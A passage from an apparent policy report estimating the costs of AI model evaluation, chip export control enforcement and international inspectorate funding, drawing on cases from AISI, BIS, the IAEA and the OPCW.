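
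An international AI inspectorate would probably face hiring constraints more like the AI Office's than AISI's, and more money would ease only some of them. Member states would want their own nationals on the staff, and common pay scales would make it hard to pay a few specialists more. Member states' security services might also object to particular recruits.

### The cost of testing a model

Benchmarks are standard tests that give a model a fixed set of problems and score its answers. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the cost of running benchmarks on the newest models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Newer models often work through a problem at length before answering, and every extra step uses computing power.

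The same paper found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling quickly. This helps a company that wants an old capability at a lower price much more than it helps a regulator, which has to test the most capable models as they appear.

The Institute for Progress's 8 per cent for computing could therefore go out of date quickly. If all $5.7 million went on frontier benchmarks and their cost tripled each year, they would cost about $17 million after one year and $51 million after two. If the cost rose 18-fold each year, it would pass $100 million after one year. An evaluator could limit the increase by running fewer problems. Developers could also provide free use of their models, but an evaluator that relied on this to afford its tests would be less independent.

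People also have to interpret the results. A model's score depends partly on its "scaffolding", the software that lets it use tools and work through a task in stages, so evaluators have to try several versions of that software to see what the model can do. They may then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to learn whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was flawed.

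Testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, is harder still. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. An evaluator who checks only that the booking exists could miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. Evaluators have to examine every step, and there is no standard procedure for this.

Some tests also need secret information and secure facilities. The Institute for Progress's estimate has no separate item for these facilities, although its allowance for overhead may cover some. The institute expects CAISI to develop tests involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons with other agencies, such as the Department of Energy, which pay their own experts. An international body would have to borrow such experts from its members or hire its own, and the members might not want it to see their weapons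 research.

Access to the models may cost little, but it depends on the law. AISI has voluntary agreements with the major developers. The AI Office can now demand access, so it doesn't have to bargain, but it still needs staff who know what to ask for and lawyers in case a company refuses.

### What the money has bought

AISI has the longest list of results. It has tested more than 30 advanced models and published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, according to the DSIT annual report for 2025/26. Its free testing software, Inspect, is used well beyond Britain. Dividing a year's budget by 30 gives £2.2 million per model, which is a poor estimate of the cost of a test because AISI did the tests over several years and its budget also paid for research.

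CAISI published evaluations, including one in 2025 of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but has since stopped. In August 2026 Congress began asking why. By then the center had lost two directors in four months. The government hired the first in April and fired him within days, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The director of NIST has been running the center in addition to NIST.

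The Associated Press also says the government recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that politicians will soften or suppress its findings, while others think the closer connection could bring it more money. More money would pay for more tests, but the public would learn little from them if CAISI still couldn't publish the results.

The AI Office has had less time to show results. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to reduce a risk, and fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

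On 29 August the office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Forkast. It issued no fines in the first 32 days, but that is too soon to tell whether enforcement works, because such an investigation would normally take many months.

If the office assigned all 40 people in its safety unit to those 30 developers, it would have little more than one person per company to read the replies, evaluate models and follow up complaints. The office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and 60 independent experts advise it, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

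Some think the EU AI Office needs far more staff. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that its safety and compliance units alone should have at least 200 people. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. At €130,000 each, 160 people would cost about €21 million a year. The EU could easily afford that, but hiring them might be harder.

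The AI Office's budget covers only part of the AI Act's public cost. National authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems, and the European Commission says effective enforcement depends on member states giving these authorities enough resources.

### Work that companies pay for

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm.

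In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive pledged to do the same. Later that month six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The administration hasn't said how it will monitor compliance. Illinois will require annual audits of large AI developers starting in 2028.

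No company has yet been through several years of such audits, so their cost is a matter of assumptions. An illustration for one large developer might look like this:

- Five embedded evaluators, at between $350,000 and $1 million each: $1.75–5 million a year
- Ten auditors for 500 hours each, at $400 an hour: $2 million a year
- Ten of the company's own specialists to answer questions and prepare evidence, at $1 million each: $10 million a year

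The total is about $14–17 million per company, or $83–102 million for the six companies in the accord, which is similar to what Britain spends on AISI. Most of the cost is for the companies' own employees. Each company would spend less than 0.2 per cent of the cost of a $10 billion training run.

Audits could become more expensive. Large technology companies pay their financial auditors tens of millions of dollars a year, and an AI auditor who had to repeat a company's tests would also need a lot of computing power. Delay could cost more than the fees. If a new model would bring in $2 billion a year, a one-month delay while auditors finish would cost about $167 million in sales.

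In 2021 the European Commission made more detailed estimates for the AI Act's rules on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It calculated that complying would cost €6,000–7,000 for a typical system worth €170,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for having it checked. Together that is 5–9 per cent of the system's price. The Commission listed the tasks the law requires and multiplied the hours each should take by average wages.

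This method works reasonably well for paperwork, but it depends on guesses about how long each task takes and how much of it companies would have done anyway. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, led a study for the Commission that added a cost for companies without a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to check its own work. Setting one up would cost €193,000–330,000, and maintaining it would cost about €71,400 a year. These costs would be very small for a large company but unaffordable for a business with one €170,000 product.

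Estimates for the whole economy vary even more. Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) used figures from the same study to predict a cost of €31 billion over five years. Researchers at CEPS replied that it applied the cost of high-risk systems much too widely, since most AI products would not be high-risk, and that many companies already did some of the required work. Their objection seems right. The total cost of a rule can depend more on how many products it covers than on the cost of compliance for each one.

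Nobody can yet check these predictions against experience, because the EU has postponed its main high-risk rules until December 2027. The predictions are also a poor guide to the cost of regulating the most advanced models, because the work of writing the documents doesn't grow in proportion to the number of chips used in training. Taking 5–9 per cent of a $10 billion training run, or $500–900 million, would therefore overstate the cost.

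A company that chooses and pays its own evaluator can limit what the evaluator sees, or end the arrangement after a critical report. A public body could instead control the work and charge the company. Under a November 2025 proposal published by the Council of the EU, the Commission would organise tests of certain high-risk systems before they went on sale and charge the developers. The public body would still need enough specialists to judge the testers' work, which would be difficult for CAISI on $10 million a year.

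## Enforcing chip export controls: staff, cost and leakage

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces the rule far beyond US borders. This is the closest existing case to policing compute internationally, and there are actual budgets, staff numbers and estimates of how many chips reached China despite the rule.

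### Licences, checks and prosecutions

A company that wants to export a controlled chip applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which consults other departments before it decides. BIS handled about 30,500 applications for all kinds of goods in 2025 and took an average of 62 days for each, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

The rules on chips keep changing. In April 2025 the US government restricted exports of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and in July it reversed course. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that by January 2026 the administration was willing to let China buy the more powerful H200 if the United States received 25 per cent of the money from the sales.

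BIS also sends officers to visit buyers. These end-use checks find out whether a buyer is genuine or, after shipment, whether it still has the goods. BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the year to September 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment. They covered every kind of controlled product, so only some involved AI chips.

The host country has a say in when an officer can visit. In 2023 BIS put 31 parties in China on a list of buyers it could not verify, because they had failed to schedule checks in time, according to testimony by BIS official Kurland (2024).

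BIS can fine violators itself, while the Justice Department prosecutes criminal cases. In fiscal 2025, BIS investigations led to the conviction of 65 people and companies for smuggling goods including guns and aircraft parts. BIS also imposed $108 million in civil penalties.

### What enforcement costs

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, asked Congress to more than double funding for his enforcement unit (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). He said its resources were "spread too thin" and its officials had more cases and leads than they could handle.

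| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole bureau | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 12 | 25 | 65 |

The figure of 12 comes from Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), and the totals for 2026 and 2027 come from Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*. Congress may well give BIS less than it wants, as it did for 2026, when the administration asked for $303 million for the whole bureau and got $235 million.

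Officers abroad carried out roughly 1,600 checks in fiscal 2025, about 88 per cent of the total. If there were 12 of them all year, each averaged about 135, or nearly three a week. That leaves little time to count thousands of chips or investigate who owns the company that bought them.

Dividing the enforcement unit's $87 million by 1,840 checks gives $47,000 per check, close to the €57,000 the IAEA spends per field verification. But most BIS enforcement staff work in the United States, many of them as criminal investigators, so the visits themselves must cost much less. The $87 million excludes the cost of the FBI agents and prosecutors who work on the same cases.

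Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that more agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told Congress that the unit generated $192 million in fines and penalties in fiscal 2025, more than twice its budget, which appears to support his claim.

However, half of that came from a $95 million penalty on Cadence Design Systems, which sold chip-design software. Penalties also rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, far faster than the staff grew. The total evidently depends on a few big settlements with companies that can afford them, so an extra agent may raise nothing by catching a smuggler who can't pay.

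### How many chips got through

The largest prosecution began in March 2026, when the Justice Department charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors say a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 as part of a scheme to supply China. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*.

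One defendant, a broker, pleaded guilty on 12 November. Super Micro's co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the third man is still at large, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Super Micro itself is not a defendant.

Other cases are smaller but still involve large sums compared with BIS's budget. Singapore charged three people in February 2025 in a case involving $390 million of transactions. In October 2026 American agents arrested the owner of a Californian computer company over more than $300 million of servers, as Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reported. Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in August and allege that 74 of 130 servers reached China.

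Researchers have tried to estimate the total, including the chips nobody caught.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The first comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The newsletter ChinaTalk built on this work. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses the most detailed method, which combines two calculations.

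Epoch AI's first calculation starts with indictments and press investigations, which together allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI reduces this total to account for false or exaggerated claims and for chips that may never have reached China, then scales it up for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that a quarter of smuggling is detected, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

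The estimate depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. A quarter of 530,000 is about 130,000, which is roughly how many alleged chips remain after the discounts. If 80 per cent of smuggling came to light, those chips would imply a total of about 165,000, and if only 10 per cent did, the total would be 1.3 million. Two cases, Super Micro and a press investigation of a cloud company in Singapore, also supply almost 90 per cent of the 282,000.

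The second calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by how much each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gives a central figure of 700,000. The two results are reassuringly close, though both use some of the same press reports.

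At the price per unit of computing power in the Super Micro case, 660,000 H100-equivalents would be worth about $12 billion. BIS wants a total of $179 million more a year for enforcement.

### Why so many got through

CNAS blames the scale of the smuggling, and the uncertainty about it, partly on BIS's shortage of money. It calculates that smugglers' profits from just three reported cases were probably more than twice BIS's annual enforcement budget. But there is some evidence that management is also a problem at BIS. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reports that BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, yet the agency had no long-term plan for how many staff it needed.

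Some obstacles would remain no matter how many people BIS hired. Selling controlled chips isn't illegal inside China, so the Chinese police have no reason to help. A suspect who stays abroad may never face trial. Inspections can also fail. In the Super Micro case, a Commerce Department officer went to check on servers in December 2025, but prosecutors say the servers had already gone to China.

Chinese companies have also used advanced chips without smuggling them, by renting time on machines in other countries. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found that Chinese-owned firms in the United States had advanced Nvidia chips and had leased or sold some of them to companies in Southeast Asia. Stopping this kind of access requires new rules as well as more agents.

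The controls may also have worked fairly well despite the leaks. In Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips make up a third of China's computing power but only about 3 per cent of the world's. That would leave China with roughly a tenth of the world total, smuggled chips included. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so buyers got less for their money. ARI, an advocacy group that wants more money for BIS, argues both that the controls have hampered China and that billions of dollars' worth of chips slipped past them (ARI 2026).

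Some price evidence suggests that China did not have a severe chip shortage. CNAS cites a September 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Nobody knows how many chips China would have bought without the controls.

The price of smuggled chips is better evidence of which explanation matters most than the number of prosecutions, which could rise because of either more smuggling or better detection. If BIS gets its extra agents and the price in China then rises relative to prices elsewhere, money was probably a serious constraint. If arrests go up and the price doesn't move, new smugglers are probably replacing the old ones. Changes in the rules would make this test harder to interpret, since each new ban or exemption also affects the price.

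Random checks would be better still. BIS mostly visits buyers it already suspects, so the share that fail is a poor guide to how many chips are diverted overall. If 3 per cent of all exported chips had been diverted and BIS checked 1,000 at random, it would expect to find about 30 missing, and chance would rarely push the number below 20 or above 40. That estimate would be far more precise than any in the table. BIS would need a list of who holds the chips. It could compile one if companies had to notify it of every export and change of ownership, as CNAS proposes.

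To test whether the controls constrained buyers, researchers would need to know what Chinese developers couldn't do for lack of chips. Data on rental prices, waiting times and the size of training runs would help show this.

### Cheaper ways to enforce the rules

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to show whether they have been diverted. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The Chip Security Act was not yet law.

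Its cost and value depend on which method the department picks. The options include location signals from the chip, inspections and written assurances from companies, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Written assurances would cost almost nothing, but a smuggler who falsifies export papers would falsify those too. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill asks only for "periodic" inspections, which a cheat could prepare for if they came at regular intervals.

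Location signals look like good value. The servers would cost at most about $12.5 million a year, compared with about $18 million for the 40 extra officials BIS wants to post abroad, based on the unit's average budget per position. However, someone would still have to follow up on the alerts.

The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March, but Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately the company could meet them. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to adopt its tracking software.

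Congress is also considering a bill to pay informants, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which passed the Senate in May 2026 and went to the House. Informants would receive 10–30 per cent of the fines the government collects, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. On a fine the size of Cadence's, that would be $9.5–28.5 million.

BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of every credible report. Its investigators already have more leads than they can handle, so this could add to their workload before it led to more convictions. An informant who exposed a company with no money would also get little or nothing.

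### Withholding chips as a penalty

BIS has begun using access to chips to influence other governments. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence for advanced chips. Officials will consider how well each country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with BIS, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. Countries that tolerate evasion could also face restrictions on what they sell to the United States.

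The same rule limits remote access. A data centre anywhere in the world may need a licence for its American chips if it provides a Chinese company with computing power above a set limit, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) converts to about 750 H100s. In a year, that many chips could carry out a training run just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Exporters and data centres bear much of the cost because they have to investigate who owns their customers.

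This resembles the Secure Chips Agreement that Belfield proposes, except that the United States alone decides who has complied. His version would begin with a registry of chips, then add records of each transfer and random audits. The registry would supply the list that BIS lacks.

China's experience suggests that withholding chips is better at raising a country's costs than at stopping it from building something. Even Epoch AI's lower figure for smuggling, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is 36 times the number needed for a year-long training run of 10²⁶ operations. Controls could keep a country well behind in total computing power without preventing it from completing one large training run.

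### What a treaty would change

A treaty would make some of this work easier. BIS is trying to find chips that buyers want to hide, in countries that don't have to give it access. Treaty members would agree to declare their chips and admit inspectors, who could compare sellers' records with buyers' and ask about any differences. Members could also make undeclared sales illegal at home. The large leaks from the American controls are therefore a poor guide to how many chips would go missing among members that mostly intended to comply.

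They are a better guide to what would happen if a member decided to cheat, because a government that runs its own smuggling operation has more money and protection than a private broker. An international agency would also lack powers that BIS and its partners rely on, such as arresting people and seizing goods.

Enforcing a treaty that limited training would also be a much broader job than enforcing export controls. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mostly checks who has the chips, and the United States doesn't need to inspect its own data centres to enforce a ban on exports to China. Under the treaty, regulators would have to check what chips were being used for in every member country, including the United States and China, which have the most.

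Treaty members that withheld chips from non-members would have to enforce export controls at their own borders, as BIS does now. Each member that made or resold chips would need licensing officials, investigators and prosecutors. If ten such members each spent what BIS's enforcement unit received for 2026, the total would be $1.2 billion a year, more than twice the IAEA's regular budget. Most would need less, since BIS polices many goods besides chips.

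## How international bodies are funded and what happens when members do not pay

An international inspectorate can't tax anyone, so it depends on governments or companies to send it money every year. In 2026 the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates both ran short of cash because some members paid late or not at all, even though the members had approved both budgets. An AI inspectorate would be more exposed to this problem, because its largest funders would probably be the United States and China, where it would also do most of its inspecting.

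### Where the money comes from

Most international bodies charge each member an assessed contribution, which it is legally required to pay. The United Nations sets each country's share by its "capacity to pay", using a formula that includes national income, population and foreign debt, according to Pew Research Center's *How the United Nations is funded, and who pays the most* (2025). In principle, this gives an agency a predictable income. But it also gives the richest members a strong reason to keep the budget small, since they pay most of any increase.

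Other bodies charge members according to how much they benefit. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, bases contributions on the tonnage of each country's merchant fleet, and the World Trade Organization uses each member's share of trade, as Curl notes. Panama and Liberia, which register many foreign-owned ships, therefore pay the IMO more than most rich countries.

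An AI agency could similarly charge countries for each AI chip on their territory. The IAEA's regular budget provides €171.4 million a year for verification, which would come to less than €9 per chip if spread over the world's roughly 20 million AI chips. A per-chip charge would give governments an incentive to leave chips off their declarations, but few would risk getting caught to save that amount per chip.

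Voluntary contributions are easier to raise because the agency doesn't need every member's agreement, but donors can attach conditions and stop giving at any time. The UN's children's fund and its World Food Programme are funded entirely this way, and the World Health Organization (WHO) gets more than 75 per cent of its budget from voluntary contributions. Curl reports that some observers suspected the WHO was slow to declare the coronavirus an emergency because it feared losing China's donations. That seems doubtful, since China gave it little voluntary money at the time. The WHO had a stronger reason to be tactful, because it needed China's permission to send experts to Wuhan.

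Donors have had a clearer effect on the WHO's priorities. For years it spent far more on eradicating polio, a cause donors liked, than on heart disease, cancer and diabetes, which kill many more people. In 2022 its members agreed to raise assessed contributions to about half its core budget by the end of the decade. The increase would not have protected it from losing a large member, and the United States, long its biggest funder, has since left.

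Fees and sales are a smaller source of funding. The International Organization for Standardization earned nearly a third of its 2023 revenue from royalties on the sale of its standards. The International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates the use of radio frequencies, covered 20.9 per cent of its 2024 budget with publication sales, filing fees and similar charges. An agency that depends on fees has a reason to sell more of whatever it charges for, whether or not its members need it.

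Agencies also keep reserves to cover their costs until late contributions arrive. The UN borrowed a record $607 million from its reserves in 2024. It started 2026 with none left, according to Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls*. A reserve can cover the gap when members pay three months late, but the agency can't refill it if they never pay.

One of the UN's own rules has made its cash shortage worse. If the UN bills members for $100 million but collects and spends only $80 million, the rule treats the other $20 million as unspent and makes the UN credit it to members, even though nobody paid it. Secretary-General António Guterres complained in early 2026 that the UN was "expected to give back cash that does not exist" (Macao News, *The UN is on the verge of financial collapse*). In July, UN officials were still warning that the money could run out by the end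 of August, although the General Assembly had changed the funding procedure to help (Louis, 2026, *UN risks going broke by August end*).

### The IAEA's frozen budget

In The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources*, John Tilemann, a former Australian diplomat at the IAEA, and John Carlson trace the Agency's money troubles back several decades. In the 1960s the main Western contributors began meeting informally as the Geneva Group to restrain the costs of international bodies. In the 1980s the group began imposing "zero real growth" across the UN system, and it later moved to the stricter "zero nominal growth", which makes no allowance for inflation.

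The switch from zero real growth to zero nominal growth left the IAEA with €51.0 million less over 2026 and 2027 than it would otherwise have had, a reduction of about 5 per cent. With inflation at 3 per cent, a frozen budget buys 14 per cent less after five years and 26 per cent less after ten. A frozen budget would strain an AI inspectorate much sooner, because the number of chips is doubling about every nine months, so the money available per chip would halve in that time even without inflation.

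Governments that insisted on a tight regular budget often paid extra for the programmes they cared about. Tilemann and Carlson object that this gives those donors too much influence over the Agency's priorities. A donor can decide what its gift pays for without consulting the other members, who all have a say in how the regular budget is spent.

In June 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told its board that the Agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of its members had not yet paid that year's contributions, including some with the largest bills, according to the European Union's statement in *Financial situation of the IAEA* (EEAS, 2026). The Agency had already looked for savings, such as cuts to staff benefits.

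The United States and China together owe 45 per cent of the regular budget, about €199 million, and both have increasingly paid late. If they paid nothing and everyone else paid in full, the money would run out around 20 July at a steady rate of spending. Those two countries alone could therefore have caused a shortage on this scale, although many other members also paid late.

Governments sometimes pay late because of their budget schedules, not because they refuse to pay. Since the 1980s the United States has usually paid its contributions for a calendar year out of the budget year that begins that October, so its money often arrives when most of the year is over. Agencies can plan for this if they have a large enough reserve and believe the payment will come.

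The IAEA did not shut down in August. It opened its annual conference on 14 September, as Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026) reported, and its inspectors visited Iran's Bushehr power plant that month. It isn't clear whether late payments arrived, the Agency put off other spending, or both. Tilemann and Carlson still described the crisis as "ongoing" in September. They mention rescheduled and cancelled activities as one consequence of such uncertainty, and no budget would show it.

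### How the OPCW ran out of money

The OPCW's rules give members 30 days to pay after they receive their bills. In 2025, late payments forced it to take €3.0 million from its reserve, and it narrowly avoided taking more that November. It sent out the bills for 2026 in December 2025. In March 2026, its head at the time urged members to pay promptly so as not to jeopardise its work, according to the OPCW.

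By October the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had received less than 65 per cent of the year's contributions, according to the Russian news report *ОЗХО приостановит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов на €20 млн* (Life.ru). The weapons expert Greg Koblentz told Reuters that the United States had paid only 20 per cent of its €17 million share (report carried by The Times of Israel). On 23 November the new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that a quarter of the annual budget was missing and that the OPCW had used up its €8 million reserve.

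The unpaid quarter of the budget was about €20 million. If the United States had paid nothing more since October, it owed €13.6 million of this, or about two-thirds. Other members must have owed the remaining €6–7 million, so the OPCW would have had a shortfall even if the United States had paid in full, though its reserve could have covered it.

Dallafior, the head of the OPCW, ordered every division to pause operations from 1 December and review its plans for 2027, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1*. She also warned that planned operations would have to stop from 1 January unless overdue contributions arrived very soon, according to Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января*.

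Pausing inspections would save the OPCW little, because it would still have to pay its inspectors while they stayed in The Hague. The OPCW spends about €6.9 million a month. If 74 per cent of that goes on staff, as at the IAEA, stopping all travel and other non-staff spending for a month would save at most €1.8 million, less than a tenth of the shortfall.

Donations didn't solve the problem either. El Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027.. اعرف السبب* reports that Germany gave €1.4 million and Spain €350,000 in November, but that this money was for specific purposes, such as training and missions to Syria, and could not fill the gap in the operating budget. *Spain allocates €300,000 to support OPCW missions in Syria* (Alsaidi, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for Spain. The December pause included the deployments to Syria, even though donors were paying for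 part of them. Donors can cover an inspector's travel, but missions still need the regular budget to employ the inspector.

### What the United States says

The State Department told the *Washington Post* in October that it supported the OPCW's mission but wanted the organisation to use its budget as efficiently and effectively as possible. The department said it constantly assesses whether the OPCW can use American taxpayers' money responsibly, according to Prime's *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026). On 24 November a spokesperson declined to comment on specific payments and repeated that the mission and the efficient use of money both mattered, according to Head Topics' *OPCW事務局長が財政危機を表明 米国拠出金未納が主因*. In the statements reported, the department did not dispute the debt or say when the United States would pay.

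Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, points out that two leading non-proliferation agencies reportedly face limits on their US funding even though the State Department has said that both directly advance American security.

In August, Grossi said he didn't find the United States' decision to withhold money from the UN "illogical", since it pays 22–25 per cent of the budget and dislikes the institution's direction, according to TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors*. He added that assessed contributions are still an obligation. He was running for UN secretary-general at the time, and the United States can veto candidates, so he had a reason to be diplomatic.

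Withholding money can work as a bargaining tactic. Del Valle recalls in *Trump heads to annual UN meeting facing billions in unpaid dues* that Senator Jesse Helms blocked American contributions in the late 1990s to make the UN adopt reforms. In 2000 the UN agreed to cut the maximum share that any one country pays from 25 to 22 per cent. But withholding money from the OPCW to make it more efficient has so far made it less efficient. Dallafior said in October that her staff were drawing up emergency financial plans instead of doing their main work.

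A government can also withhold money selectively. Russia said in 2023 that it and several partners would keep withholding the part of their OPCW contributions that funds the team investigating who carried out chemical attacks in Syria (Sputnik, *Russia to Withhold Part of Contribution to OPCW That Funds US-Imposed Team*, 2023). In an AI agreement, a government could refuse to fund inspections of its own data centres but pay the rest of its contribution on time.

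### Penalties that come too late

UN members lose their vote in the General Assembly once they owe more than two years' contributions. The IAEA and the OPCW have similar rules. Tilemann and Carlson think the threat of losing the vote has been enough to prevent very long defaults at the IAEA. That may be true, but an agency can run out of money long before a member loses its vote.

The OPCW's reserve was worth about five weeks of spending. A member that owed €17 million a year and paid only 20 per cent would add €13.6 million to its debt each year. After two and a half years, its debt would reach the two-year limit of €34 million and it could lose its vote. It could put that off indefinitely by paying a little more, and taking away its vote would not bring in any money.

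The quickest penalty for not paying is embarrassment. Business Standard's *Iran slams US over unpaid OPCW dues* (2026) reported that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, accused the United States of "crippling the world's chemical weapons watchdog". Criticism from Iran seems unlikely to persuade the Trump administration to pay.

### Curl's five principles

In 2024 Curl proposed five principles for funding an international AI organisation:

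1. Calculate mandatory contributions so that the interests of the members and the organisation line up, as the IMO does with tonnage.
2. Be flexible with members that can't pay, but keep penalties for those that won't.
3. Make sure the core work could continue if every voluntary contribution disappeared.
4. Adopt formal rules for gifts that donors tie to a purpose.
5. Earn some income from the organisation's own activities.

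The third is good advice but much too weak. The OPCW's routine inspections depend on assessed contributions, which Curl treats as reliable, but those contributions failed to arrive. A better test is whether the agency could keep working for a year if its largest contributor paid nothing. To pass, the OPCW would have needed a reserve of at least €17 million, about twice what it had. An agency with the IAEA's verification budget that relied on two rivals for 45 per cent of its money would need about €77 million to keep working for a year if neither paid.

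This also creates a problem for the first principle, because a charge based on chips, or on most other measures of who benefits from AI, would send the largest bill to the United States. That looks fair, but it would give the most important country the agency inspects even more power to stop the inspections. Curl would cap each member's contribution, which helps, but smaller members would then have to pay more for an agency that spends little time in their countries.

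As an example of flexibility, Curl cites CERN, which let Greece suspend its fees during the country's debt crisis in 2011. Unlike Greece, the members that caused most of the funding problems in 2026 could easily pay. The penalties Curl suggests for such members, such as withholding technical assistance or computing power, would hardly affect the United States. Cutting off inspection reports might, because information about a rival's data centres is the main thing a government would join for. But that could also end the agreement, since neither side would keep accepting limits it could no longer check.

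Curl borrows three rules for tied gifts from the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas. A project would need a minimum number of donors, no donor could provide more than a set share of its budget, and the organisation would decide in advance which conditions it accepts. These rules would limit a donor's influence over an AI agency, but they could also force the agency to turn money away in an emergency if only one or two governments were willing to help.

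Curl's own idea for earning income is to charge for audits. He counts about 45 companies with the resources to build their own foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Charging each about $200,000 a year gives:

45 × $200,000 = $9 million a year

He rounds this up to $10 million. That would cover about 5 per cent of a budget the size of the IAEA's verification budget, and only if the audits cost nothing to carry out. At $400 an hour, a $200,000 fee pays for 500 hours, or one auditor for about three months. That might be enough for a review of documents, but a thorough examination of a leading developer would cost far more, so the agency could lose money on every large company it audited.

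Companies could afford to pay more. Curl notes that complying with American financial reporting rules cost listed companies an average of $2.2 million a year. Raising the IAEA's €171.4 million (about $188 million) from the same 45 companies would take $4.2 million from each. Amazon would barely notice a flat fee that large, but a new company would struggle to pay it, so charging by company size would make more sense.

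### A levy on AI investment

One way to do that is a small levy on the capital spending of the largest AI companies. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. To raise the IAEA's verification budget from the midpoint of that range, the rate would be:

$188 million ÷ $730 billion ≈ 0.026 per cent, or 2.6 cents per $100

Adding the €51 million that the IAEA hopes donors will give for verification raises the rate to 3.4 cents. At 3 cents, the companies would pay the following amounts.

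| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Levy at 3 cents per $100 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $66 million | 30% |
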